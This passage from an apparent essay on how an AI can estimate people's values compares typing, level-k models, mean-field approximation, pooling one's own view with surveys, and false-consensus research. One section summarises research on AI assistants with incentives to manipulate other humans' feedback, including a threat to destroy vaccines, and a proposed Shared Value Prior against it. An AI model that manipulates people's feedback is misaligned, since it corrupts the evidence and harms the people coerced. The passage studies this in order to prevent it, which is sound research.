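*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) can save most of this work by assuming that the other agent sees the full state of the world. The computation needed for the prediction then grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning and the planning horizon, and the predicting agent can solve its own problem in polynomial time. However, the assumption means that the other agent never has a false belief about the physical world. In the test with Sally and the toy, the model would wrongly predict that she looks where the toy really is.

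### A small set of types

To use types, an estimator chooses a few descriptions of beliefs and values, works out how an agent fitting each description would judge each option, decides which description fits each target, and reuses the judgments for all targets of the same type. For 50 options and two types, this takes 100 evaluations and one label per target.

The estimator usually has to learn each type's evaluation from reports, and dividing the reports among types leaves fewer for each. Suppose there are K equally large types, with a spread of τ_W² within each type and τ² in the whole population. The estimator has one report from each of n residents, with independent reporting noise σ². It wants to predict the evaluation of someone outside this sample, whose type it knows. If it draws the n residents at random from the whole town and predicts their average for everyone, its expected squared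 error is

τ² + (τ² + σ²)/n

The first term is the target's distance from the true average, and the second is the error in the estimated average. If the estimator instead collects n/K reports from each type and predicts the average for the target's type, the error is

τ_W² + K(τ_W² + σ²)/n

Grouping people into types reduces the first term because people of the same type are more alike. It usually increases the second term because each average comes from fewer reports. The following figures are for 20 reports, two types and σ² = 4.

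| Population | τ² | τ_W² | Error with one average | Error with two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types differ a lot | 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| Types differ a little | 0.1 | 0 | 0.305 | 0.40 |

In the second population, everyone of the same type agrees exactly, but types still make the predictions worse. The two types' true averages are only 0.63 apart, and the standard error of each estimated average is also 0.63. Rearranging the two formulas shows that types have the smaller error when

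(n + 1)(τ² − τ_W²) > (K − 1)(τ_W² + σ²)

In the second population, this requires more than 39 reports. In Ann and Bob's town with σ² = 100, two reports are enough, because one report from each type gives an error of 100, while averaging two randomly chosen residents gives about 509. Using types is therefore better than using a single average when the population is divided, but worse when it is homogeneous.

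More reports can support more types, but the number of types rises slowly. Suppose evaluations are uniformly distributed over some range, and the types divide this range into K equal slices. The spread within each type is τ²/K². If we leave out one small term, the error is τ²/K² + Kσ²/n, which is lowest when K is about (2nτ²/σ²)^(1/3). If τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, 20 reports support about two types and 20,000 reports support about 21.

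Sun, Li and colleagues derived the same cube-root rule in *Heterogeneous Mean Field Game Framework for LEO Satellite-Assisted V2X Networks* (2026) for mixed fleets of cars, trucks and autonomous vehicles that share a communications network. With more vehicle types, their model captures the fleet's diversity better but has fewer vehicles from which to estimate each type's behaviour. They calculated that a fleet of 100,000 needs only about 28 types. In their simulations, the best number of types grew as the fleet size to the power 0.334, close to the theoretical one third. The theoretical exponent falls to one fifth if two variables describe each vehicle's state instead of one. Their error measures how far the vehicles are from an equilibrium, so the trade-off is similar but the quantity they estimate is different.

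### Limited depth of reasoning

People may stop reasoning about one another after a step or two, and if so, a model of them can stop there too. In one game, each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In a level-k model, level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22. In a cognitive hierarchy model, players assume that the others are a mix of all the levels below their own. If levels 0 and 1 are equally common, a level-2 player expects an average of about 42 and picks 28. If all the players were fully rational and knew this about each other, they would pick 0.

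A player's level describes only their beliefs about what others will do. The estimator computes level 0, uses it to compute level 1, and so on, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the depth.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, tested how well such models predict real choices. They pooled ten published sets of experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games, scored it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. A score of 90 means the choices in the held-out games were 10⁹⁰ times as probable under the model as under random play.

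| Model | Fitted parameters | Score (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy without errors | 1 | about 90 |
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 to 2 | 5 | 108.66 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 110.48 |
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 to 3 (best score) | 7 | 113.48 |

In the quantal models, players make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more. The five-parameter model was the best of those already in the literature. A two-parameter model gave the held-out choices about 66 times the probability that the five-parameter model did. The seven-parameter model scored highest, but its results varied more between divisions of the data. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter model. They also warn against judging models by how well they fit their training data. One model ranked fifth on its training data and fourteenth on new games.

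Wright and Leyton-Brown compared these models with Nash equilibrium, where everyone responds perfectly to everyone else. In 82% of the games, some people chose actions that had zero probability in every equilibrium. Even with random errors added, equilibrium predicted worse than all five established behavioural models on all but two datasets. In the five-parameter model, about 32% of players were at level 0. Assuming that a third of people choose at random therefore predicts behaviour better than assuming that everyone reasons perfectly, which supports using a crude model of the target over a detailed model of an ideal reasoner.

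The advantage per choice is smaller than the scores suggest, because each score multiplies the probabilities of many separate choices. Even if each score covers only the tenth of the data held out in each round, the two-parameter model gave each choice only about 20% more probability, on average, than random play did. The experiments also provide little evidence about values, because the experimenters set the payoffs and the models had to predict how people reasoned about known rewards.

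Richer models have also improved since then. İşeri and Bayraktar (2026), in *The Learning Approach to Games*, cite work by Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown in which a neural network predicted people's choices better than all of these behavioural models. A detailed model of other people can therefore beat a crude one, given enough training data. But the network learned from other people's choices, so its success is not evidence for self-simulation.

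### Minimal mental models

An estimator that uses types still has to decide which distinctions between people to keep. In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) choose these distinctions based on the decision the modelling agent has to make. They simulated a school bully who is deciding whether to pick on a victim and has to predict how the teacher will respond. The teacher can do nothing, or she can scold or punish the bully, an onlooking student or the whole class. The bully models her using three weights for how much she cares about the bully, the onlooker and the victim. The weights add up to 1, so varying them in steps of 0.1 gives 66 possible teachers.

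The simplest way to shorten this list is to merge any two models that lead the teacher to behave in the same way. Pynadath and Marsella tried this for 66 kinds of bully, who differed in how much they wanted power, approval and harm to the victim. Each needed only four or five models of the teacher. The number fell to between two and four when they also merged models that the bully could confuse without losing expected utility. For example, a bully who cares only about hurting the victim has no reason to distinguish between teachers who would punish him and those who would not. Seven of the 66 kinds could use a single model of the teacher, which amounts to not modelling her at all, and lose no more than 10% of their expected utility.

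The list shrinks so much because incentives rule out most behaviour. The teacher had 2,401 possible policies but chose only eight of them across all 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher. For instance, it would make no sense for her to punish the bully only when he behaves well.

Zeng and Doshi used the first kind of merging in a graphical version of the interactive POMDP. They showed that keeping one model from each group with identical behaviour does not change the agent's best decision. But the agent has to solve every candidate model first to find these groups exactly, so they also tried skipping any candidate whose beliefs were very close to those of a model already solved. This was about ten times as efficient as an earlier clustering method and reduced decision quality by a similar amount.

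Merging models by behaviour can discard information that the estimator needs for value learning. For example, a resident with Ann's utilities and a credence of 0.1 in a flood would evaluate the barrier at +1, and one with Bob's utilities and a credence of 0.3 would evaluate it at +4, so both would vote for it today. If both then accept a survey's estimate of 0.15 for the risk, their evaluations become +6.5 and −8. Pynadath and Marsella's method compares behaviour across every situation the estimator considers, so it would distinguish these residents only if the estimator had considered such a survey.

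The method also produces models that are minimal for the modeller's purposes, so a bully can safely ignore a difference that matters only to the teacher. An AI that is supposed to serve the residents cannot ignore differences that matter only to them. Pynadath and Marsella allow for modellers that care directly about what others think. For example, a teacher may prefer being liked to being feared, even if her students obey her either way. If an AI's utility depends on the residents' evaluations, the second kind of merging will preserve differences that matter to them.

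### Mean-field models

When thousands of agents affect one another, a mean-field model replaces them with their average behaviour. Each agent responds to the overall distribution of what everyone is doing, and no single agent changes it noticeably. The estimator starts with a guess at this distribution, works out how a typical agent would respond, calculates the distribution those responses would produce, and repeats until the two distributions match. The amount of computation in each round does not depend on the number of agents, whereas modelling every pair of residents in a town of 10,000 would mean modelling about 50 million pairs.

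The approximation improves as the population grows. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved bounds for cooperating agents who fall into K classes and are identical within each class. With one class, the error bound is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many agents halve it. With several classes, the bound depends on what the agents respond to:

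- If they respond to the joint distribution across all classes, it is proportional to (Σ√Nₖ)/N, where Nₖ is the number of agents in class k.
- If they respond to each class's distribution separately, it is proportional to Σ(1/√Nₖ).
- If they respond only to totals for the whole population, it is a weighted sum of (Σ√Nₖ)/N and 1/√N.

Small groups can make a large difference. In a town of 9,975 house owners and 25 houseboat owners, the first expression gives 0.0105, only slightly more than the 0.01 for a single class of 10,000. The second gives 0.21, of which the houseboat owners account for 0.20. If residents pay attention to what houseboat owners in particular are doing, the behaviour of a few individuals matters, and an average does not describe it well.

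Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow every agent to be different and replace them all with one average agent. They measure the error by how much any agent could gain by abandoning the policy derived from this simplified model. Their bound is of order 1/√N + α + β, where N is the number of agents, α is the most that any agent differs from the average agent in how its situation changes in response to events, and β is the most that any agent differs from the average in rewards. A larger population reduces only the first term. β is the important term for value learning, and because it is a maximum, a single agent with unusual values can determine it.

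Differences between agents need not cause a permanent error if the model tracks them. Ying (2026), in *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models*, retains the full distribution of agents' characteristics. The mean squared error in the predicted share of agents in each state is of order 1/M, where M is the number of agents, so it vanishes as the population grows. If agents are identical, this result only requires the model to settle reliably into an equilibrium. In a mixed population, changing one agent's starting state must also have only a small, fading effect on the whole, and a slight change in the mix of agents must not make the equilibrium jump. Ying applies the result to an epidemic in which people differ in how easily they catch the disease. *Second-Order Steady-State Approximation of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) adds a correction that reduces the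 error in the predicted average to less than order 1/M.

All of these bounds concern the behaviour of populations, and a good forecast for a population can be a poor one for its members. Even an exact estimate of the town's average evaluation matches neither Ann's evaluation nor Bob's. A forecast can also be good for each member but poor for the population. In an example of Ying's, all agents are in the same state, so the share of agents in any given state is always zero or one. If all the residents took their view of the barrier from one newspaper, an estimator could be right that each had a 50% chance of supporting it and badly wrong to expect an even split. Mean-field models are more useful for supplying one of the target's credences, such as how many of his neighbours Bob should expect to pledge money.

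### Inferring values from other values

Types learned from reports don't help with an option nobody has reported on. De Font-Reaulx argues that population statistics work well for recommending music, because many people have heard the same songs, but that many human situations are too personal to have close precedents. New technologies and new kinds of catastrophe have no precedents at all. Because people value many things only as a means to other things, de Font-Reaulx proposed in 2025 to infer some of a person's values from the rest.

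De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value *r*, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes *x* that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) = [P(x ‖ o) − P(x ‖ not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

The second line rearranges the original. The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what would happen if someone brought *o* about. This matters because people who get vaccinated, for instance, may already have a higher risk of flu, which would make vaccination look less useful than it is.

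Bob's utilities for the barrier, +60 in a flood and −20 otherwise, could come from simpler values. Suppose the barrier costs him 20, a flooded home would cost him 100, and he believes that in high water the barrier would cut the chance of his home flooding from 90% to 10%. In a flood, the barrier is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 to him. Now the council proposes a pump that would cost him 5 and cut the chance from 90% to 60%. The pump would be worth +25 to him in a flood and −5 otherwise. Because his credence in a flood is 0.1, his evaluation of the pump is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2. The estimator therefore predicts that he would narrowly oppose the pump, even though nobody has given an opinion on pumps.

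A utility function with only the +60 and the −20 would not support this prediction, because it would leave out why Bob values the barrier. De Font-Reaulx thinks that inverse reinforcement learning often makes this mistake. If a system observes a woman getting a flu vaccination, it may infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself and fail to infer that she wants to avoid flu.

However, the same utilities can have several explanations. Bob might instead value his home at 200 and believe that the barrier would reduce the chance of flooding by only 40 percentage points. The barrier would still be worth +60 to him in a flood, but his evaluation of the pump would be +1 instead of −2. The estimator therefore needs to know his beliefs about how things work as well as his values. De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal with examples and a formula but reports no experiment.

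The proposal also relies on people being somewhat similar. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health, which is safe to assume of almost anyone. Assuming that a stranger shares one's views on how to weigh money against tradition or privacy is much riskier, and a mistake in that assumption would affect every value inferred from it.

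### Misassigned types and stereotypes

Types can make predictions worse if the estimator assigns too many people to the wrong ones. Suppose half the town judges the barrier at +23 and half at −12, and the estimator has both values right but gives a quarter of the residents the wrong label. Its mean squared error is 0.25 × 35², or about 306, the same as if it had predicted the town average for everyone. If it mislabeled more than a quarter, predicting the average would be more accurate.

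The estimator can reduce this error by allowing for its uncertainty. If it assigns a 75% probability to someone judging as Ann does, it should predict 0.75 × 23 + 0.25 × (−12) = 14.25. Doing this for everyone lowers the error to about 230. The weighting pulls each prediction towards the town's average, as shrinkage does in pooling.

Some mistakes reduce an agent's expected utility much more than others. For one kind of bully in Pynadath and Marsella's simulation, dropping one of the four remaining models of the teacher could reduce the bully's expected utility by up to half. For 14 of the 66 kinds of bully, relying on a single model could result in negative utility. Before merging two types, an estimator should therefore calculate how much utility the agent would lose by confusing them.

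The objection that types are stereotypes applies even when the labels are accurate. Suppose the residents labelled as judging like Ann are half homeowners, who rate an option at +35, and half tenants, who rate it at +11. The type's average of +23 is correct for the group but 12 points too high for every tenant. If homeowners and tenants disagree in the same way about other options, the average will overstate the tenants' evaluations each time. Collecting more reports does not help, because it does not reduce the spread within a type. The same objection applies to language models that answer as a typical member of some group.

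Defenders of types can reply that full projection also assigns everyone to a single type, based only on the estimator itself. An estimator that uses types can at least base them on what people have said and done instead of on their income or neighbourhood. It can also reassign people as it learns more about them and split a type that turns out to be too broad. With σ² = 100, separating homeowners from tenants would improve the predictions even with only one report from each group.

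But someone has to notice that owning a home matters before making that split, and the estimator has to know who owns one. The replies also deal only with accuracy. A tenant might object to an estimator guessing her views from her group even when the guess is right. The estimator could meet that objection by asking her, but not by using a better set of types.

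## The case for combining one's own view with evidence about others

Ann values the flood barrier at +23. Full projection predicts +23 for every resident. A second approach predicts the town's average for everyone and gives her evaluation no special role. A third, pooling, treats her evaluation as one observation of the town. The observation is some evidence about what other residents think, and the estimator weighs it against any other evidence available.

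### One's own answer as a sample of one

The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this approach in 1989, in response to research on the "false consensus effect". Ross, Greene and House gave that name in 1977 to the common finding that people who choose an option give higher estimates of its popularity than people who reject it. Many psychologists considered this irrational, since the two groups cannot both be right. Dawes replied that a person's own choice is evidence about other people's choices, just as any randomly selected person's choice would be. Dawes (1999) added that correlation is symmetric. If knowing how common an opinion is helps to predict whether one person holds it, then knowing that one person holds it helps to estimate how common it is.

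Suppose Ann has no idea how popular the barrier is, and thinks every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Her best estimate of support is 1/2. She then thinks about the barrier and finds that she is in favour. If she is effectively a random resident, a town with 80% support was four times as likely to produce a supporter as a town with 20% support. She should therefore give more credence to the higher levels. Weighting each level θ by the probability θ of drawing a supporter gives a probability density of 2θ, and the new estimate is its mean:

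∫₀¹ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3

Bob opposes the barrier, so by the same reasoning he estimates support at 1/3. Their estimates now differ by 33 percentage points, and neither has made a mistake. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, compare this to a woman drawing a blue chip from an urn while her fiancé draws nothing. She should expect more blue chips in the urn than he does. Krueger and Clement accept Dawes's point in principle, but argue that people give their own answers more weight than the statistics justify.

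The disagreement should disappear once both people have the same information. If *k* out of *n* people are in favour, counting the estimator, the estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose Ann and Bob learn each other's answers and those of three random neighbours, one of whom is in favour. Both then know that two out of five people support the barrier, so both should estimate support at 3/7, or about 43%. If Ann's estimate is still higher than Bob's, at least one of them is giving their own answer too much weight. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) use this stricter test in *The False Consensus Effect*, calling the effect false only if people treat their own choice as stronger evidence than a random group member's.

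The figure of 2/3 depends on Ann's starting assumption that all levels of support are equally likely. If her starting beliefs average 1/2, her estimate after finding that she is in favour is 1/2 plus twice the variance of those beliefs. The variance is large if she expects the town to be nearly unanimous but doesn't know in which direction. Christoph Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* gives a simple model of this kind. Two states of the world are equally likely, and a majority *p* of people lean towards one action in the first state and towards another in the second. Someone who leans towards an action should expect another person to share that leaning with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 if the majority is 90%, but only 0.52, barely above chance, if it is 60%. One's own view is therefore most informative about other people's views in a homogeneous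 population.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs about other people's beliefs. With a 90% majority, a supporter should expect others to think, on average, that she is about 70% likely to be a supporter. This matters for options such as pledging money to the barrier.

Krueger and Clement give an example in which 70% of film-goers like each of two actors, 30% like each of two others, and a person's four opinions are independent. A randomly chosen person's tastes then correlate positively with the actors' popularity 65% of the time and negatively 8% of the time. The rest of the time, the correlation is zero or undefined. If the majorities were 90% instead of 70%, the correlation would be positive about 95% of the time.

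One objection is that some people know their tastes are unusual. Vanberg replies that they could know this only about situations they have met before, and that in a new situation even they might reasonably start by assuming their reaction is the most common one. This seems to overstate how far they can rely on their own reaction, since someone who has been in the minority on ten previous town projects has some reason to expect to be in the minority on the eleventh. An AI system has even less reason to regard itself as a random resident, unless its past evaluations have tracked the residents'.

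### How much weight one's own evaluation deserves

With numerical evaluations, the weight depends on two variances. Suppose the town's evaluations have an unknown mean *m* and a known spread τ². Before judging the option, the estimator's best guess at *m* is m₀, and s² is the variance of its uncertainty about *m*. Its own evaluation Vₑ is a random draw from the town, so Vₑ misses *m* by an amount with variance τ². If the estimator moves a fraction *w* of the way from m₀ to Vₑ, the expected squared error in its estimate of *m* is (1 − w)²s² + w²τ². This is lowest when

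w = s² / (s² + τ²)

The formula requires the error in the initial guess to be independent of how the estimator's own view differs from the mean. It does not require normal distributions, although with normal distributions it gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem.

Suppose Ann's initial guess for the town's mean is 0, with s² = 300, and her own evaluation is +23. If she believes the spread is also 300, the weight is 0.5 and she should predict 11.5 for a random neighbour. With a spread of 100 she should predict 17.25, and with a spread of 900 only 5.75. Full projection is the limiting case where the estimator knows almost nothing about the town except that its residents are very alike. If the estimator already knows the mean, s² is zero and its own view adds nothing to a prediction for a random resident.

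An estimator from outside the town has to replace τ² with ω², the average squared distance between its evaluations and the residents' mean. The weight on its own evaluation then becomes s²/(s² + ω²). The AI that evaluates the barrier at +45.5 is 40 points above the true mean of 5.5. If it is typically this far off in either direction, ω² is 1,600 and the weight is about 0.16. Starting from the same guess of 0, it would predict about 7, compared with about 22.5 if it wrongly treated itself as a random resident. To find ω², the AI has to compare its evaluations with people's on earlier options. If its evaluations turn out to be always too high, it can also subtract the difference.

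If the target is a friend or relative, one's own view is still useful even when the mean is known. If the estimator's and the target's evaluations have correlation ρ, the best prediction is m + ρ(Vₑ − m), with an expected squared error of τ²(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.5, full projection and predicting the mean both have an error of τ², while the weighted prediction has an error of 0.75τ².

### One's own view against a survey

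The table below compares the methods in a mixed population (τ² = 1) and in one whose members are more alike (τ² = 0.1). The estimator is a random member of the population and knows its own view without noise. Reports come from other randomly chosen members, with independent noise of variance σ² = 4. Unless the table says otherwise, the target has not yet reported. The estimator has no initial guess about the population mean, except where the mean is known.

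| Method | Expected squared error | Mixed (τ² = 1) | Similar (τ² = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full projection | 2τ² | 2 | 0.2 |
| Average of n reports, n = 20 | τ² + (τ² + σ²)/n | 1.25 | 0.305 |
| Own view pooled with 20 reports | τ² + 1/(1/τ² + n/(τ² + σ²)) | 1.2 | 0.167 |
| Known mean | τ² | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average of the target's own m reports, m = 4 | σ²/m | 1 | 1 |
| Known mean pooled with the target's 4 reports | 1/(1/τ² + m/σ²) | 0.5 | 0.09 |

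Setting the first two formulas equal shows that projection beats a survey only while the number of reports is below

n = 1 + σ²/τ²

The estimator's own view is as informative about the population mean as 5 reports in the mixed population and 41 in the similar one, because its average squared error is τ², while a single report's is τ² + σ². Pooling the estimator's view with the reports is more accurate than using either alone. With 5 reports in the mixed population, projection and the survey each have an error of 2, while the pooled prediction has an error of 1.5.

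However, this advantage comes entirely from assuming that people know their own evaluations without noise. That is doubtful, because participants in the kidney study often changed their answers to the same question. If the estimator's knowledge of its own view is as noisy as anyone's report, projection has an error of 2τ² + σ², and a single report from a random resident does just as well, however homogeneous the population. An AI that can average many runs of its own judgment could remove most of this noise, but it would still have to belong to the population to gain the advantage.

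It also takes far fewer reports to beat the projection of an unusual estimator. In Ann and Bob's town, with σ² = 100, a random resident's projection has an error of about 612, and two reports are enough to beat it. A single report from a random resident has an error of about 712, which is already lower than the 1,906 for the AI at +45.5. For a single option, even a survey of 41 people takes little effort. Avoiding a survey by using projection matters more when there are thousands of options, or when nobody can be asked in time.

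A survey of one's friends is less informative than these formulas imply. One explanation for false consensus given in *False Consensus About False Consensus* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2013) is that people mostly meet others like themselves. Suppose that 0.3 of the mixed population's spread of 1 lies between social circles and 0.7 within them. Even with unlimited reports from one circle, the expected squared error for someone from another circle is 1.3, which is higher than the 1.25 from 20 random reports. The estimator's own view and its friends' reports also share the circle's bias, so an estimator that counts them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

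### Asking the target, and partial pooling

Reports from the target are the only evidence in the table that can reduce the error below τ². An estimator that knows the mean and has *m* reports from the target has two independent pieces of evidence. The mean has an expected squared error of τ², and the average of the reports has an expected squared error of σ²/m. The best combination puts a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²/m) on the reports and the rest on the mean, which gives an error of 1/(1/τ² + m/σ²).

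Four reports cut the error from 1 to 0.5 in the mixed population, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 in the similar population, where the initial estimate was already close. Halving the error takes σ²/τ² reports, which is 4 in the mixed population and 40 in the similar one. An estimator that can ask only a limited number of questions should therefore ask about the options people disagree about.

Moving someone's own reports towards the group average in this way is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. Suppose the estimator knows that the town's mean is 5.5 and has one report from Bob, whose true evaluation is −12. With τ² at about 306 and σ² = 100, the weight on his report is 0.75. If he reports −20, the estimator predicts about −13.7, which is much closer to the truth, but if he reports −5, it predicts about −2.4, which is farther from the truth than his report. On average, partial pooling reduces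 the squared error from 100 to about 75. The weight rises to 0.97 for someone who has answered ten times, so the group average matters most for people with the fewest reports. The group can be the whole town or only the target's type, in which case the variance within the type replaces τ².

In practice the estimator has to work out τ² and σ² by surveying the same people more than once. With *m* reports per person, the variance of people's average reports estimates τ² + σ²/m, so subtracting σ²/m leaves an estimate of τ². This estimate can be negative by chance, in which case it is usually set to zero.

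A homogeneous population is hard to recognise this way. Suppose ten residents of the similar population give four reports each, all errors are normally distributed, and the estimator knows σ². The variance of the ten averages should be about 1.1, but its standard error is about 0.5, five times the true spread of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 970 residents, and a survey that large would already provide a good estimate of the mean. The estimator can save effort by pooling data on τ² from earlier, similar options, if the spread on those is a guide to the spread on this one.

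Underestimating τ² and overestimating it have different effects. With a known mean and four reports per person, an estimator that treats the mixed population as the similar one has an average error of about 0.83 instead of 0.5. It moves every estimate almost all the way to the mean, so its predictions are worst for people with unusual views. The opposite mistake raises the error in the similar population from 0.09 to about 0.28. This error comes mostly from reporting noise and is not concentrated in any particular group. A Bayesian estimator can hedge by assigning credences to several values of τ² and averaging the resulting predictions.

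### How many informants a culture needs

Anthropologists have a related problem when they study a culture from outside. They don't know the right answers to their questions, or which informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed cultural consensus theory to solve both problems at once. Each informant has a competence D, the probability of knowing the culture's answer to a question. Otherwise the informant guesses among L possible answers. Two informants therefore give the same answer with probability

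DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

On true-or-false questions, two informants with competence 0.7 should agree 74.5% of the time. The researcher can also work backwards from how often two informants agree to the product of their competences. With three or more informants, there are at least as many pairs as unknown competences, so the researcher can estimate each informant's competence without an answer key. Bayes' theorem then gives more weight to the more competent informants. For example, if an informant with competence 0.8 answers "true" and one with competence 0.2 answers "false", the probability that the answer is "true" is about 0.86.

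Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, adjusted for guessing. The method got every answer right except one, where most students wrongly believed the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton. With only four students, two of them weak, it got 37 out of 40.

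They also calculated how many informants a researcher needs. The figures below are for true-or-false questions at a confidence level of 0.999. The agreement rates follow from the formula above.

| Average competence | Expected agreement between two informants | Informants needed to settle 95% of questions | Informants needed to settle 99% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 29 | well over 30 |
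| 0.6 | 68% | 17 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 74.5% | 10 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 8 | 12 |

The required sample shrinks quickly because people differ less and their reports are less noisy. The noise falls because, in this theory, informants agree more as a result of each being more reliable. If only the spread between people falls, the required sample shrinks much less. With the noise fixed at σ² = 4, estimating the mean with an expected squared error of 0.1 takes 50 reports in the mixed population and 41 in the similar one.

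The theory assumes that every question has one answer for the whole culture, that informants answer independently, and that all the questions are equally hard. Romney and colleagues tested the first assumption on data from a Guatemalan city, where Weller had asked people which of 27 diseases were contagious and which needed "hot" or "cold" medicines. On contagion, the average correlation between informants was 0.69, and all 24 informants agreed about nine diseases. On hot and cold medicines, the average correlation was 0.13, and there was no disease on which everyone agreed. Statistical analysis found the single dominant pattern that the theory requires in the answers about contagion, but not in those about medicines. People from the same city can therefore agree on one subject and disagree on another, so an estimator should measure the spread separately for each kind of option.

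Romney and colleagues restrict the method to shared knowledge and say that personal preferences need other models. If applied to evaluations, the method would treat Bob's opposition to the barrier as ignorance of the town's true opinion and give his answers less weight. But the check for a single dominant pattern could still be useful in value learning, to test whether one average can represent a group before anyone relies on it.

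### The Shared Value Prior

In the cases so far, the estimator's predictions have no effect on the people it observes. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, consider an AI assistant that learns what its own human wants from that human's behaviour, alongside other assistants doing the same. One assistant may then gain by manipulating another assistant's human so that the other assistant learns the wrong goal. Ward and colleagues propose a Shared Value Prior, under which each assistant assumes that all the humans have similar reward functions. Another person's honest choices are then evidence about what the assistant's own human wants, and manipulation would destroy that evidence.

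In the example, there are two teams during a pandemic, each with a human and an AI. Each human has a preference θ between 0 and 1, and their team's reward is θ times the number of type-one vaccines plus (1 − θ) times the number of type-two vaccines. The humans say which type they prefer, and the AIs then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. The AI on the manipulating team can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the other human's best response is to give in and provide no truthful feedback.

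The prior works here if the AI assumes that the humans' preferences differ by less than 1/18. Making 90 type-one vaccines gives a reward of 90θ and making 50 of each gives 50, so making 90 of type one is better only when θ is above 5/9, which is 1/18 above the point of indifference, 1/2. Suppose the AI's human prefers type one and the other human prefers type two. Their preferences lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and differ by less than 1/18, so both are within 1/18 of 1/2, and both humans do better with 50 of each. If the AI had silenced the other human, it would have known only that its own human preferred type one, and could have made 90 of those by mistake.

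This is the weighting formula applied to other people's choices. If an observer's uncertainty about the population mean has variance s², the correlation between two members' evaluations, for that observer, is s²/(s² + τ²). The Shared Value Prior assumes that this is close to 1. But the information may rarely change the decision. Suppose the first human's θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the second's is equally likely to be anywhere within 1/18 of it. They prefer different types in only one game in 36, and in those games making 50 of each raises the first team's reward by an average of about 3, from 47 to 50. Similarity also reduces the potential gain from manipulation, though, because the other team's AI would usually make the same vaccine anyway.

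When Ward (2022) summarised the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether the solution was temporary at best. Once an AI has learned all it can about its human's reward, it has nothing more to learn from other people's choices and can start manipulating those people. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false, especially for a temporary benefit. Ward, who had already listed both problems as drawbacks, replied that the AI might stay uncertain for longer if the human is also uncertain, or if preferences change over time or between contexts. Ward was unsure about endorsing the prior but thought that an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution.

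Shah's objection is stronger in a large population. A commenter on the post pointed out that once an AI has observed enough people without manipulating them, it loses little by manipulating the rest, and Ward agreed. In the similar population, an eleventh report reduces the expected squared error in the estimated mean by 0.037, but a 1,001st reduces it by only 0.000004. Ward added that when there are many potential manipulators, any one of them can spoil the evidence for everybody. Ward also proved that if a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes, and doesn't care which people behave in which way, their behaviour carries no information about what they want. The loss may be less severe in practice, but even a suspicion of manipulation can make the evidence less useful.

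Later work on learning rewards from several agents need not fix the relationship between them in advance. *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses Bayesian methods to infer each agent's own preferences and how much it values the welfare of others. A system could likewise infer how similar people are, starting with a range of possible values for τ² and narrowing it as people report. The system would then rely less on the assumption that Shah thought might be false, but it would still lose its reason to leave people alone once it had learned enough from them.

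## How well people predict others from themselves

In 1931 Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam also expected more cheating by other students. More than a hundred later studies found the same pattern for other behaviour and opinions, according to Krueger and Clement. In theory, this projection should help people predict others who resemble them or about whom they know little else. Experiments can test whether people are similar enough for projection to help, and whether they project less when they are not.

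### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket has filmed the reader praising its food and asks to use the film in an advertisement. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said which they would choose themselves.

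| Choice | Share who chose it | Estimate by those who chose it | Estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote to cut the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |

On average, students who chose an option estimated its popularity to be 17 points higher than students who rejected it did. In a second study, 80 students classified themselves on 34 characteristics, including their fears, habits and political expectations. For 32 of these, students who placed themselves in a category thought it was more common than other students did.

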